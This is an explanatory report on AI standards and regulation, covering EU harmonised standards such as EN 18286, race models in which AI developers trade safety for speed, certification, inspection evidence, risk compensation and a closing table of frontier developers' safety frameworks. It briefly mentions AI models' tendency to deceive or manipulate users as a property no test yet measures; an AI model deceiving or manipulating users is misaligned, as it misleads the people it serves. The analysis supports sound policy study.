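# Does AI's need for standards and regulation make its development riskier, and which safety and interoperability standards would help?

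## What are standards, regulation and interoperability?

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, test methods or formats for products, services or organisations. Standards fix the pitch of screw threads, the shape of electrical plugs and the way a phone joins a wireless network. Many standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are new or unfinished. The first international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023. The first European standard in support of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came out only in July 2026.

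People make two arguments about this gap. The first is that AI development is riskier because the field lacks settled standards and regulation, and that privacy, state interests and safety suffer as a result. The second is that standards work should focus on making robots and other systems from different makers work together. Readers need to know some terms before they can judge either argument.

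### Voluntary documents and binding rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous use, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The International Trade Centre's *International standards* adds that a standard is based on consensus. Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces with penalties. (The EU also calls one type of law a "Regulation".) As the Lao Trade Portal's *Technical Regulations* explains, an imported product that fails a technical regulation cannot enter the market, while one that fails only a standard can, though buyers may still refuse it.

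In practice, standards and regulation depend on each other, because laws on technology tend to specify results but not methods. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to reach "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that the Act contains no method for assessing them, so engineers cannot test a system against the Act alone. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the intended division of labour: law sets the results, standards specify reproducible ways to demonstrate them, and conformity assessment verifies the demonstration. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product or organisation meets a standard.

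*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) traces a fairness requirement from law to certification. A law requires AI systems to be fair. A standard specifies what fairness involves, a procedure sets out how to assess it, researchers and companies build tools to carry out the assessment, and an auditor certifies the result. If any of the later steps is missing, the legal requirement still applies, but two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same system.

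Bisconti and Galisai explain that in European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company can therefore claim to follow a standard while ignoring every "should" in it.

### Four kinds of standard

*Standardizing Intelligence* (2025) divides standards into those for products and those for processes and services. For AI and robots, it is more useful to divide them into four types by what they specify, though one document can belong to several types.

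Interface standards specify how systems connect. Many include a protocol, a set of rules for the messages that systems send each other. Suppose a warehouse runs mobile robots from two makers under one fleet manager, the software that assigns their tasks and routes. The fleet manager can send robots from both makers to a charging point only if they use its map coordinates and interpret the command "charge" the same way. ISO 21423, which covers communication between industrial mobile robots, is an interface standard.

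Product safety standards specify what a machine must or must not do. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, requires robots to have an emergency stop, among other things. Such requirements are hard to write for AI in general. Bisconti and Galisai note that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They conclude that general AI standards should supply common methods, and that separate documents for medicine, transport and other sectors should set the thresholds.

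A management-system standard applies to how an organisation handles risk. The leading AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which uses the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which a company sets objectives and controls, operates them, reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* notes that the standard covers a company's policies and procedures but not how its models behave under test. A buyer can therefore treat a certificate as evidence about the company, but not about its models.

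Test standards specify how to measure something. Agarwal and Nene list several for AI, including ISO/IEC TS 4213, for measuring how well a machine-learning system sorts items into classes, and IEEE 3129, for testing the robustness of image recognition services. A test standard may not set a pass mark, which often has to come from a safety standard, a law or a customer.

Measurement is also the part of traditional standards that AI fits least well. A good test gives the same result in two independent laboratories, but an AI model can produce different outputs from the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose redefining reproducibility. Laboratories would check whether a measured property, such as an error rate, stays stable when they vary the conditions in a controlled way, instead of checking for identical outputs. They would also report confidence intervals with the score. This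 seems workable for an error rate but is harder for a property such as bias or a tendency to manipulate, which depends on context and which, as Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge, no single score captures.

### Safety and interoperability are different properties

Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to exchange information and act on it correctly. Safety concerns whether a system causes harm. A system can have either one without the other, and the European Union's definition of a technical specification lists them separately, alongside quality, performance and environmental protection.

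Safety and interoperability are separate properties. A robot arm that welds behind a locked fence and exchanges no data with other machines may be very safe, but it has no interoperability. Two mobile robots from different makers may understand every message from a shared fleet manager and still hit someone, if the fleet manager sends them at full speed into an aisle where a person is kneeling and neither robot can detect people. In the definition of interoperability, "correctly" means in line with what the message meant, even if the message was a bad instruction.

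Interoperability can sometimes improve safety. According to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2012/1025*, standards ensure interoperability and compatibility, "thereby increasing safety and value for consumers". This is plausible where the hazard is a misunderstanding between machines, as when two vehicles reach a crossing and each expects the other to give way. Interoperability does not reduce hazards inside a single machine, such as a failed brake or a vision model that fails to detect a child. The quoted claim does not establish what share of the danger in robotics comes from misunderstandings, which is an empirical question.

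### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards are voluntary by default. According to the International Trade Centre, a voluntary standard becomes a technical regulation only when a regulatory authority refers to it. In the simplest case, a law names a standard and requires companies to meet it.

The EU mostly uses a softer technique. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, its product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested in support of a law. When the Commission is satisfied that a harmonised standard covers the legal requirements it aims at, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Products that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the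 legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who must now disprove conformity. The Product Compliance Institute's *EU: New EN standards for machinery* (2025) describes the same route for machinery, which includes most robots, under a separate law.

EN 18286, a standard for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems, shows how a voluntary standard gains legal effect. The Commission had considered ISO/IEC 42001 but found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, so it asked the European standards bodies for a new document. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard in support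 of the Act. It was still an ordinary voluntary document then. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when a Commission decision in the Official Journal cited it, which required no change to its text.

The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption on cybersecurity or human oversight, which the Commission has assigned to other standards. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company may also prove compliance in its own way. But it would then have to defend its approach "line by line", as Bisconti and Galisai put it, before an assessor who has never seen a similar one, and few companies will want to pay for that.

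Public purchasing is a second source of pressure. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Executive Order 14028 and the purchasing rules that followed made it a de facto requirement in the United States. Wasi and colleagues want a similar file for AI, with data on bias, energy use and the origin of training data, to spread the same way. They describe this as a route through "procurement rather than law", which overstates the contrast a little, since an executive order is an act of government. But a supplier can still refuse to meet a purchasing rule if it can do without government sales.

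Private buyers have the same power through contracts. If a warehouse operator writes a robot safety standard into its purchase order, it can sue a supplier whose robots don't meet the standard, even if no statute mentions it. Insurers can refuse to cover a customer who disregards a standard, or charge that customer more. American fire insurers also helped fund the electrical testing laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories.

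Courts can also take standards into account after an accident, when a victim sues for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Judges in common-law countries generally treat an industry's standards and customs as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but not as conclusive evidence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners at the time did not supply one. An AI developer that has met every published standard could lose on the same reasoning if the court found that the whole industry had failed to adopt an obvious precaution.

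### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), work through national standards bodies. Under the rule in ISO/IEC (1994), drafts from their joint committee on information technology need approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. In Europe the recognised standards bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, has drafted the standards for the AI Act since 2021. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes its own standards, including one that sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.

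National standards institutes have different roles. Britain's BSI writes British standards and also adopts and sells European ones. Its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) introduced EN 18286 to British companies that need to comply with the EU AI Act even though the UK is outside the EU. The American counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a government agency, and its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance.

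Industry consortia are groups of companies that agree on specifications, often faster than the formal bodies can. ISO accepted in *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) that private standards may be perfectly valid for their purpose, but objected that they do not follow the disciplines of formal international standards. ISO has an obvious interest in that comparison. The formal bodies also face concerns about process, now that a citation can give their documents legal effect. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about how the European bodies write AI standards.

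### Three claims about standards and risk

The claim that AI's need for standards and regulation makes its development riskier can mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

It may mean that AI is risky with or without standards, and needs them for that reason. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why one might think so: developers update models after release, they often do not control the data the models learn from, and for many systems nobody can explain the inner workings well enough for engineers to accept the explanation as proof of safety.

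The claim may also mean that AI is riskier *while standards are missing* than the same technology would be with them. Wasi and colleagues make this kind of claim when they describe a "standardization vacuum", in which one country may class a system as low risk and another may class it as high risk. Most of the harms they trace to the vacuum, however, are commercial: uncertainty about compliance, duplicated assessments and barriers to selling abroad. These costs are real, but a duplicated assessment doesn't injure anyone. The European Union acknowledged the gap in its 2026 law amending the AI Act, which cites delays in preparing standards. This shows that standards were late, but not whether anyone was harmed in the meantime.

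The third meaning is that standards themselves add risk. Wasi and colleagues, who want more standards, concede that established companies can control the drafting of a standard, tie it to their own tools or make it too expensive for small firms to follow, which concentrates the market. False assurance could also add risk, for example if a hospital bought a diagnostic model without running its own tests because the model's maker had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

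The claim that missing standards make AI riskier is compatible with the claim that bad standards do, since the two may be true of different standards or different harms. A common mistake is to treat evidence that AI is dangerous as evidence that missing standards make it riskier. Evidence of danger is a reason to want some remedy, but it doesn't show that the lack of a standard causes any of the danger, or that writing one would reduce it.

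## Does needing standards make a technology inherently riskier?

Needing safety rules doesn't make a technology dangerous. High-pressure steam could burst boilers before any boiler rules existed, and people asked for rules because of that hazard.

The word "inherently" makes the claim even harder to defend. An inherent risk comes with the technology whatever people do around it, but whether a standard exists depends on institutions, which can change while the technology stays the same. If a good standard would remove some of the danger, that part wasn't inherent, and the lack of a standard doesn't explain any danger that would remain.

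Demand for rules is also a poor measure of the size of a hazard, because it follows the accidents that people notice. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces how the US Congress came to regulate steamboat boilers, the country's first federal safety regulation. In 1824 an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, and a bill followed but never became law. The government paid for research after about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151, and Congress passed a law that year. Yet for most of the period in which calls for regulation grew, travel on the western rivers was getting safer per mile.

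The absence of rules can still increase the risk from an existing hazard when developers compete to be first or when buyers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

### Developers who race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

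An invented example with two equally capable developers shows the pressure this creates. Each developer chooses a safety level of 0.9 or 0.5. The less safe developer wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Winning without disaster is worth 1, and every other outcome is worth 0. The table gives one developer's expected earnings.

| | Rival chooses 0.9 | Rival chooses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
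| Developer chooses 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If both developers choose 0.9, each has a half chance of winning and then a 0.9 chance of success, for an expected payoff of 0.45. A developer that cuts to 0.5 while its rival stays at 0.9 is certain to win and expects 0.5. If the rival has already cut, staying at 0.9 earns nothing and cutting earns 0.25. Cutting is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. When both cut, each expects 0.25 instead of 0.45, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 50%. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless by temperament, and both would gain from a rule that bound them both.

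An enforced floor of 0.9 is such a rule, and it brings the risk back to 10%. Suppose a third developer then enters from a country that doesn't enforce the floor. It would earn 0.3 by matching the other two and 0.5 by cutting to 0.5, so it cuts and wins. The risk is 50% again, even though the other two developers comply.

The jump is that large only because the example allows just two safety levels. A lone outsider free to choose any level would stop at 0.89, just low enough to win, and the risk would be 11%. Two outsiders would undercut each other until both reached the lowest safety level. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' own model, when capability counts for almost nothing, the only equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone) is for teams to take no precautions. In the example, a safety floor therefore still prevents most of the risk when one developer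 is outside it, but may prevent almost none when two competing developers are.

If cutting safety yielded 0.4 instead of 0.5, two careful developers would have no reason to change, since each gets 0.45 by staying careful. Two careless developers would have no reason to change either, since whichever one raised its safety alone would lose the race. The outcome would then depend on what each expects of the other. At 0.5 only enforcement works, but at 0.4 a voluntary standard might be enough, because it gives each developer grounds to expect care from its rival.

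*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar division in a much richer model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main type they study. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader will stop and wait for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. So competition doesn't always produce a race, even with no regulator. The dangerous case is when the risk to the firms' own profits is too small to restrain them, because the risk to everyone else can still be very large.

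#### What rivals know about each other

Standards often require disclosure, so it matters whether information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Their argument also uses enmity, *e*, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

Suppose capabilities vary evenly between 0 and some maximum μ, and none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, where *s* is the level of safety and *e* is the enmity between teams. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so the teams settle at *s* = μ/(*en*),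 or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when capabilities vary more widely, because skill then matters more.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the model gives full safety and no disaster risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety for a chance of winning. When every team knows every capability, the risk is 42%, because the leader can see how close its rival is and, if the lead is narrow, has to cut safety to deter the rival from cutting further. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that if enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for teams to know every capability than only their own, though shared ignorance remains safest.

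Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so knowing about a rival can only affect how much risk they take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continuously and can use what they know to punish each other for speeding up. AI developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely, which fits the second model better. A standard for reporting internal capabilities therefore looks more likely to help than to harm, at least until some developer believes that the next step will decide the race.

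#### More competitors, and how people behave

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as fragmentation shifting a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed. When the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value to them of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

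In the same model, a firm may want regulation because a common rule would slow its competitors too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that leaders of rival firms supported the idea. Firms could also want to protect themselves from newcomers, as critics suspect, and an observer can't use the model to determine which motive is at work.

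Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding whether to release an AI system now or test it first. The advantage of moving first can push both to release too early, sometimes only because each fears missing out. But if their systems are similar and private testing is poor, each may wait to learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. Competition can therefore lead firms to release too early or too late, even when their joint interests match society's. Choi and colleagues conclude that premature release is more likely when the first-mover advantage is large and the systems are similar, and that direct regulation may then be justified.

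All of these are models, and evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a two-player race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Both preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

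In further exploratory analysis, players appeared to become more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These results fit the race models, but every player had a rival, so the experiment couldn't measure how much of the unsafe play came from competition itself.

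### Buyers who cannot judge safety

Even without a race, careful makers may lose out if customers can't tell which products were made carefully. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in the used-car market in 1970, and it applies equally to robots.

Suppose careful makers can build a warehouse robot for €12,000 that a buyer would value at €14,000, and careless makers can build one for €7,000 that a buyer would value at €8,000. Half the robots on sale are carefully made, but buyers can't tell which. A sensible buyer will therefore pay at most the average value, €11,000. Careful makers lose €1,000 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only carelessly made robots remain, they pay no more than €8,000, although they would have paid up to €14,000 for a robot they knew was carefully made.

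A test standard and a certificate can fix this market. If certification adds €500 to the cost of a carefully made robot, its maker can sell it for up to €14,000 and still make a profit. This depends on the certificate being hard for a careless maker to get. If both kinds of maker can pass, buyers still can't tell carefully made robots from carelessly made ones, and the audit has added to the cost.

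The best evidence available here suggests that management-system standards may meet this condition, even though they set requirements for procedures and not for results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis of today's ISO 45001, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and injury data for individual US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To separate this from any effect of the standard, the study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their records changed over time. Certification was associated with a 20% fall in cases of injury and illness.

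The first result matters most to buyers, because a certificate can be informative even if the standard doesn't make any firm safer, as long as safer firms are the ones that get it. The 20% figure needs more caution because companies choose when to seek certification. A firm that had just hired a determined safety manager might both apply for a certificate and have fewer accidents, and matching firms on past records would not fully correct for that.

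The mechanism also only protects buyers from products they wouldn't have wanted. A buyer may know exactly how dangerous a delivery robot is to pedestrians and still buy it because it never damages a parcel. However good the certificates are, harm to people other than the buyer calls for liability or regulation.

### Have rules reduced harm in other fields?

It is hard to establish whether rules work, because authorities usually impose them on everyone at once, often just after a bad year. Workplace inspections in California are an exception, because the state's safety regulator chose some of the workplaces it visited at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence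 interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales.

The study's comparison falls slightly short of the randomized one its title suggests, because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the regulator's draw but weren't selected. They had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. For that reason, the US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, rates the causal evidence as "moderate", though it accepts that inspections probably caused at least part of the fall.

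The same researchers later studied a federal programme for which they had the full results of the inspection lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that the trial covered 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors never reached a fifth of the selected workplaces and later visited a quarter of those not selected, so the 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. It also estimates that the agency could have prevented up to twice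 as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

An inspection costs about $3,400, so even the more cautious estimate of 0.8 serious injuries prevented puts the public cost at roughly $4,250 per injury, which is cheap. But every workplace in these studies was subject to the same safety rules, inspected or not, so the studies measure what enforcement adds to existing rules and can't show what would happen without any. The findings are rather discouraging for voluntary standards that nobody inspects, because they suggest that inspections prevent injuries that rules alone do not.

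Steam boilers provide evidence on the effect of the rules themselves, though the methods are much weaker. Langlois and colleagues estimated deaths from boiler explosions per person-mile travelled on the western rivers. They found that the 1838 law had no effect on explosions, while a stronger 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect. Their yearly figures work out to about 106 deaths per billion person-miles in 1848–52 and 19 in 1853–57. The rate then rose to 42 in 1858–60, still well below the 1848–52 level.

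Better technology arrived at almost the same time. In the years just before the 1852 law, steamboat owners adopted the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat stood at the dock. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where the older pumps stopped with the paddle wheels and the boiler could run low on water. Clearer water gauges and stronger boiler heads spread in the same years. These improvements must account for some of the fall after 1852. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more good through research than through regulation. It had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to blow up test boilers in a quarry. The experiments disproved a popular theory that water broke down into explosive gas inside the boiler, so a rule based on that theory would have protected nobody.

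Factory boilers came under a written code much later. In 1881, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported records of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in the previous year. In 1905 an explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then drew up its boiler code, first published in 1915. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some boiler makers opposed the code's limits on steam pressure. Today 49 US states have adopted parts of the code in law, and ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to it outstanding. That may well be true, but ASME sells the code, and its history gives no counts of explosions before and after the code was introduced. Better steel and the spread of electric motors would also have reduced explosions.

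### How standards can add risk

A standard can also increase risk, for example by giving false assurance. Suppose a hospital skips its own tests because a model's maker holds a certificate. If those tests would catch eight out of ten dangerous faults and the audit behind the certificate catches only three, the hospital lets seven faults through instead of two. It would have been slightly safer if it had used the certificate in addition to its own tests. The OHSAS 18001 results don't rule this out, because they compare averages. Even if certified workplaces have fewer injuries across thousands of sites, a buyer who relies on the certificate can still be wrong about a particular one.

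A standard aimed at the wrong firm can have a similar effect on suppliers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. The builder invests in safety first, the adapter adds more, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product.

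A simple example using their cost formulas and an equal split of revenue reproduces the effect. Each unit of final safety brings in 2, and adding *x* units costs a firm 0.5*x*². Without regulation, each firm adds one unit, the final product has a safety of 2, and the builder earns 1.5. If a regulator requires only the adapter to deliver at least 1.8, the builder can stop spending on safety and earn 1.8, because the adapter still makes a small profit by reaching 1.8 on its own. The rule therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.8. If the regulator also requires the builder to reach 1.2, final safety rises to 2.2. Laufer and colleagues find that regulation can backfire in this way across a wide range of settings, but only when the rules are weak and apply to the adapter alone.

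Standards can also lock in a poor method. Once a law or an inspector requires a particular device, makers have less reason to work on alternatives, and engineers have to fit it even if they think it is useless. The steamboat law of 1852 may be an example. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents Evans's patent safety guard, a controversial device that the US Treasury introduced under the law, as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service. The law seems to have saved many lives, but it may also have imposed a bad requirement.

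#### More use

A successful standard gives buyers confidence, so they buy more. Total harm is the harm per use multiplied by the amount of use. If a standard halves the harm per use but use triples, total harm rises by 50%. Total harm falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than harm per use shrinks.

Steamboats show both outcomes. Between 1833–37 and 1848–52, the death rate from boiler explosions halved, but travel rose more than fourfold, and deaths doubled from 437 to 899, according to the yearly figures in Langlois and colleagues. In the five years after the 1852 law, travel grew by almost half, yet deaths dropped to 232 because the death rate had fallen so far. These figures don't show that safer boilers caused the extra travel. A larger total isn't necessarily a worse result, since people benefit from the extra journeys. But a regulator that tracks only the death rate could report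 success while the number of deaths rises.

#### Risk compensation

People may also offset a safety gain by taking more risk. In the late 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual brakes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that these rules encouraged faster or less careful driving by making accidents less dangerous for drivers. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. His most confident conclusion was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* also reports that he found no reduction in deaths. By his account, a rise in deaths outside cars offset the fall in deaths inside them.

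Most of the replies disputed Peltzman's findings. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited research in which seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants, and objected to Peltzman's reliance on trends in published totals. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations, when reconstructed over time, were unstable and omitted important factors. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the equipment's protective effect appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Risk compensation among ordinary drivers is therefore probably real but small.

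Racing drivers are different. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* looks at Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and finds that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, by enough to leave the estimated number of casualties unchanged on average. The study covers only one sport, one decade and a small number of drivers, but the contrast makes sense because a racing driver may win the race by taking risks that would save a commuter only a few minutes.

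AI developers are closer to the racing driver, and the earlier example shows how far compensation could go. In the version where developers choose a safety level of 0.9 or 0.4, both have settled on 0.9, with a 10% risk of disaster. Suppose a new safety technique raises the risky option from 0.4 to 0.6 and leaves the careful one unchanged. Cutting corners used to yield 0.4 and now yields 0.6, more than the 0.45 from staying careful. Both developers therefore cut corners, and the risk of disaster rises to 40% even though the technique made the risky option safer.

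GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore this kind of case, which is possible but not a general law. If both developers had been cutting corners from the start, the same technique would have lowered the risk from 60% to 40%. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower risk of disaster favours racing, but that faster progress in safety favours restraint because firms don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. An enforced floor at 0.9 would have prevented the harm in the example, which is a reason to introduce safety techniques and binding requirements together.

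### What carries over to AI

The mechanisms apply to AI better than the numbers do. AI developers compete to be first, and buyers struggle to judge what they are buying. But the 9% figure from workplace inspections and the 20% figure from OHSAS 18001 don't transfer to an AI standard, because they concern sprains, cuts and falls at sites where an inspector can see the machine and the employer already has to record injuries.

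For common and visible harms, the comparison is still fairly close. A warehouse robot that hits people produces injury records like any other machine, and an inspector can watch it work. The comparison does not hold for rare disasters. If a standard halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 90% rather than 82%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the standard had worked, and the first clear evidence that it had failed might be the catastrophe itself.

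Engineers could measure a boiler's pressure and the strength of its metal, so a code could require the pressure to stay below what the metal could withstand. No comparable quantity exists for a model's tendency to deceive its users. In this respect, today's most advanced AI is more like boilers before the Franklin Institute's experiments than boilers under the ASME code. This is a reason to fund measurement research before setting detailed requirements.

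With AI, use and risk-taking could both increase more in response to standards than they did in the older cases. Steamboat travel took about fifteen years to quadruple, and every extra mile needed a boat. A software company can copy a model to millions of customers within days, so a standard that makes people trust AI more would need to cut the rate of harm steeply to keep total harm from rising. Developers also have less reason to be cautious than Formula One drivers, who may die if they take a corner too fast, because most of the danger from releasing a model too early falls on other people.

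The evidence from inspections supports enforcement within a jurisdiction, but it doesn't show what happens when some competitors are outside that jurisdiction. A factory in California can't escape inspection by outcompeting a factory abroad, whereas an AI developer not bound by minimum safety standards might outcompete those that are and expose everyone to the result.

AI regulators could copy the lottery. None will have enough staff to examine every company that uses AI to screen job applicants or steer vehicles. If a regulator picked some of these companies at random and kept the full list, which the researchers in California lacked, it could later compare complaints and injuries between the companies it inspected and the ones it didn't.

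## What happens to safety when AI developers set their own rules?

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly write their own safety rules and publish them as safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. These frameworks consist mainly of if-then commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If tests show that a model has reached a set level of dangerous capability, the company takes a set step, such as adding safeguards or delaying release.

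A safety framework serves some of the purposes of a standard, but the company that has to follow it also writes it, can change it and usually judges its own compliance. If competition pushes developers to cut safety, as the racing models predict, these frameworks are a good place to look for evidence of it.

### How the frameworks differ

The newest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The table below draws on it and on *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the wording of the thresholds.

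| Developer | Scale of harm in the framework | Thresholds for cyberattack capability | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (compliance framework) | None in its main policy, two in its compliance framework | Chief executive and a safety officer, with board approval in some cases |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Two | Leadership, which can override the safety advisory group |
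| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no figure | One | Unclear |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, with no figure | High and critical levels, which depend partly on test scores | No stated board power over release |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None stated | No defined authority |

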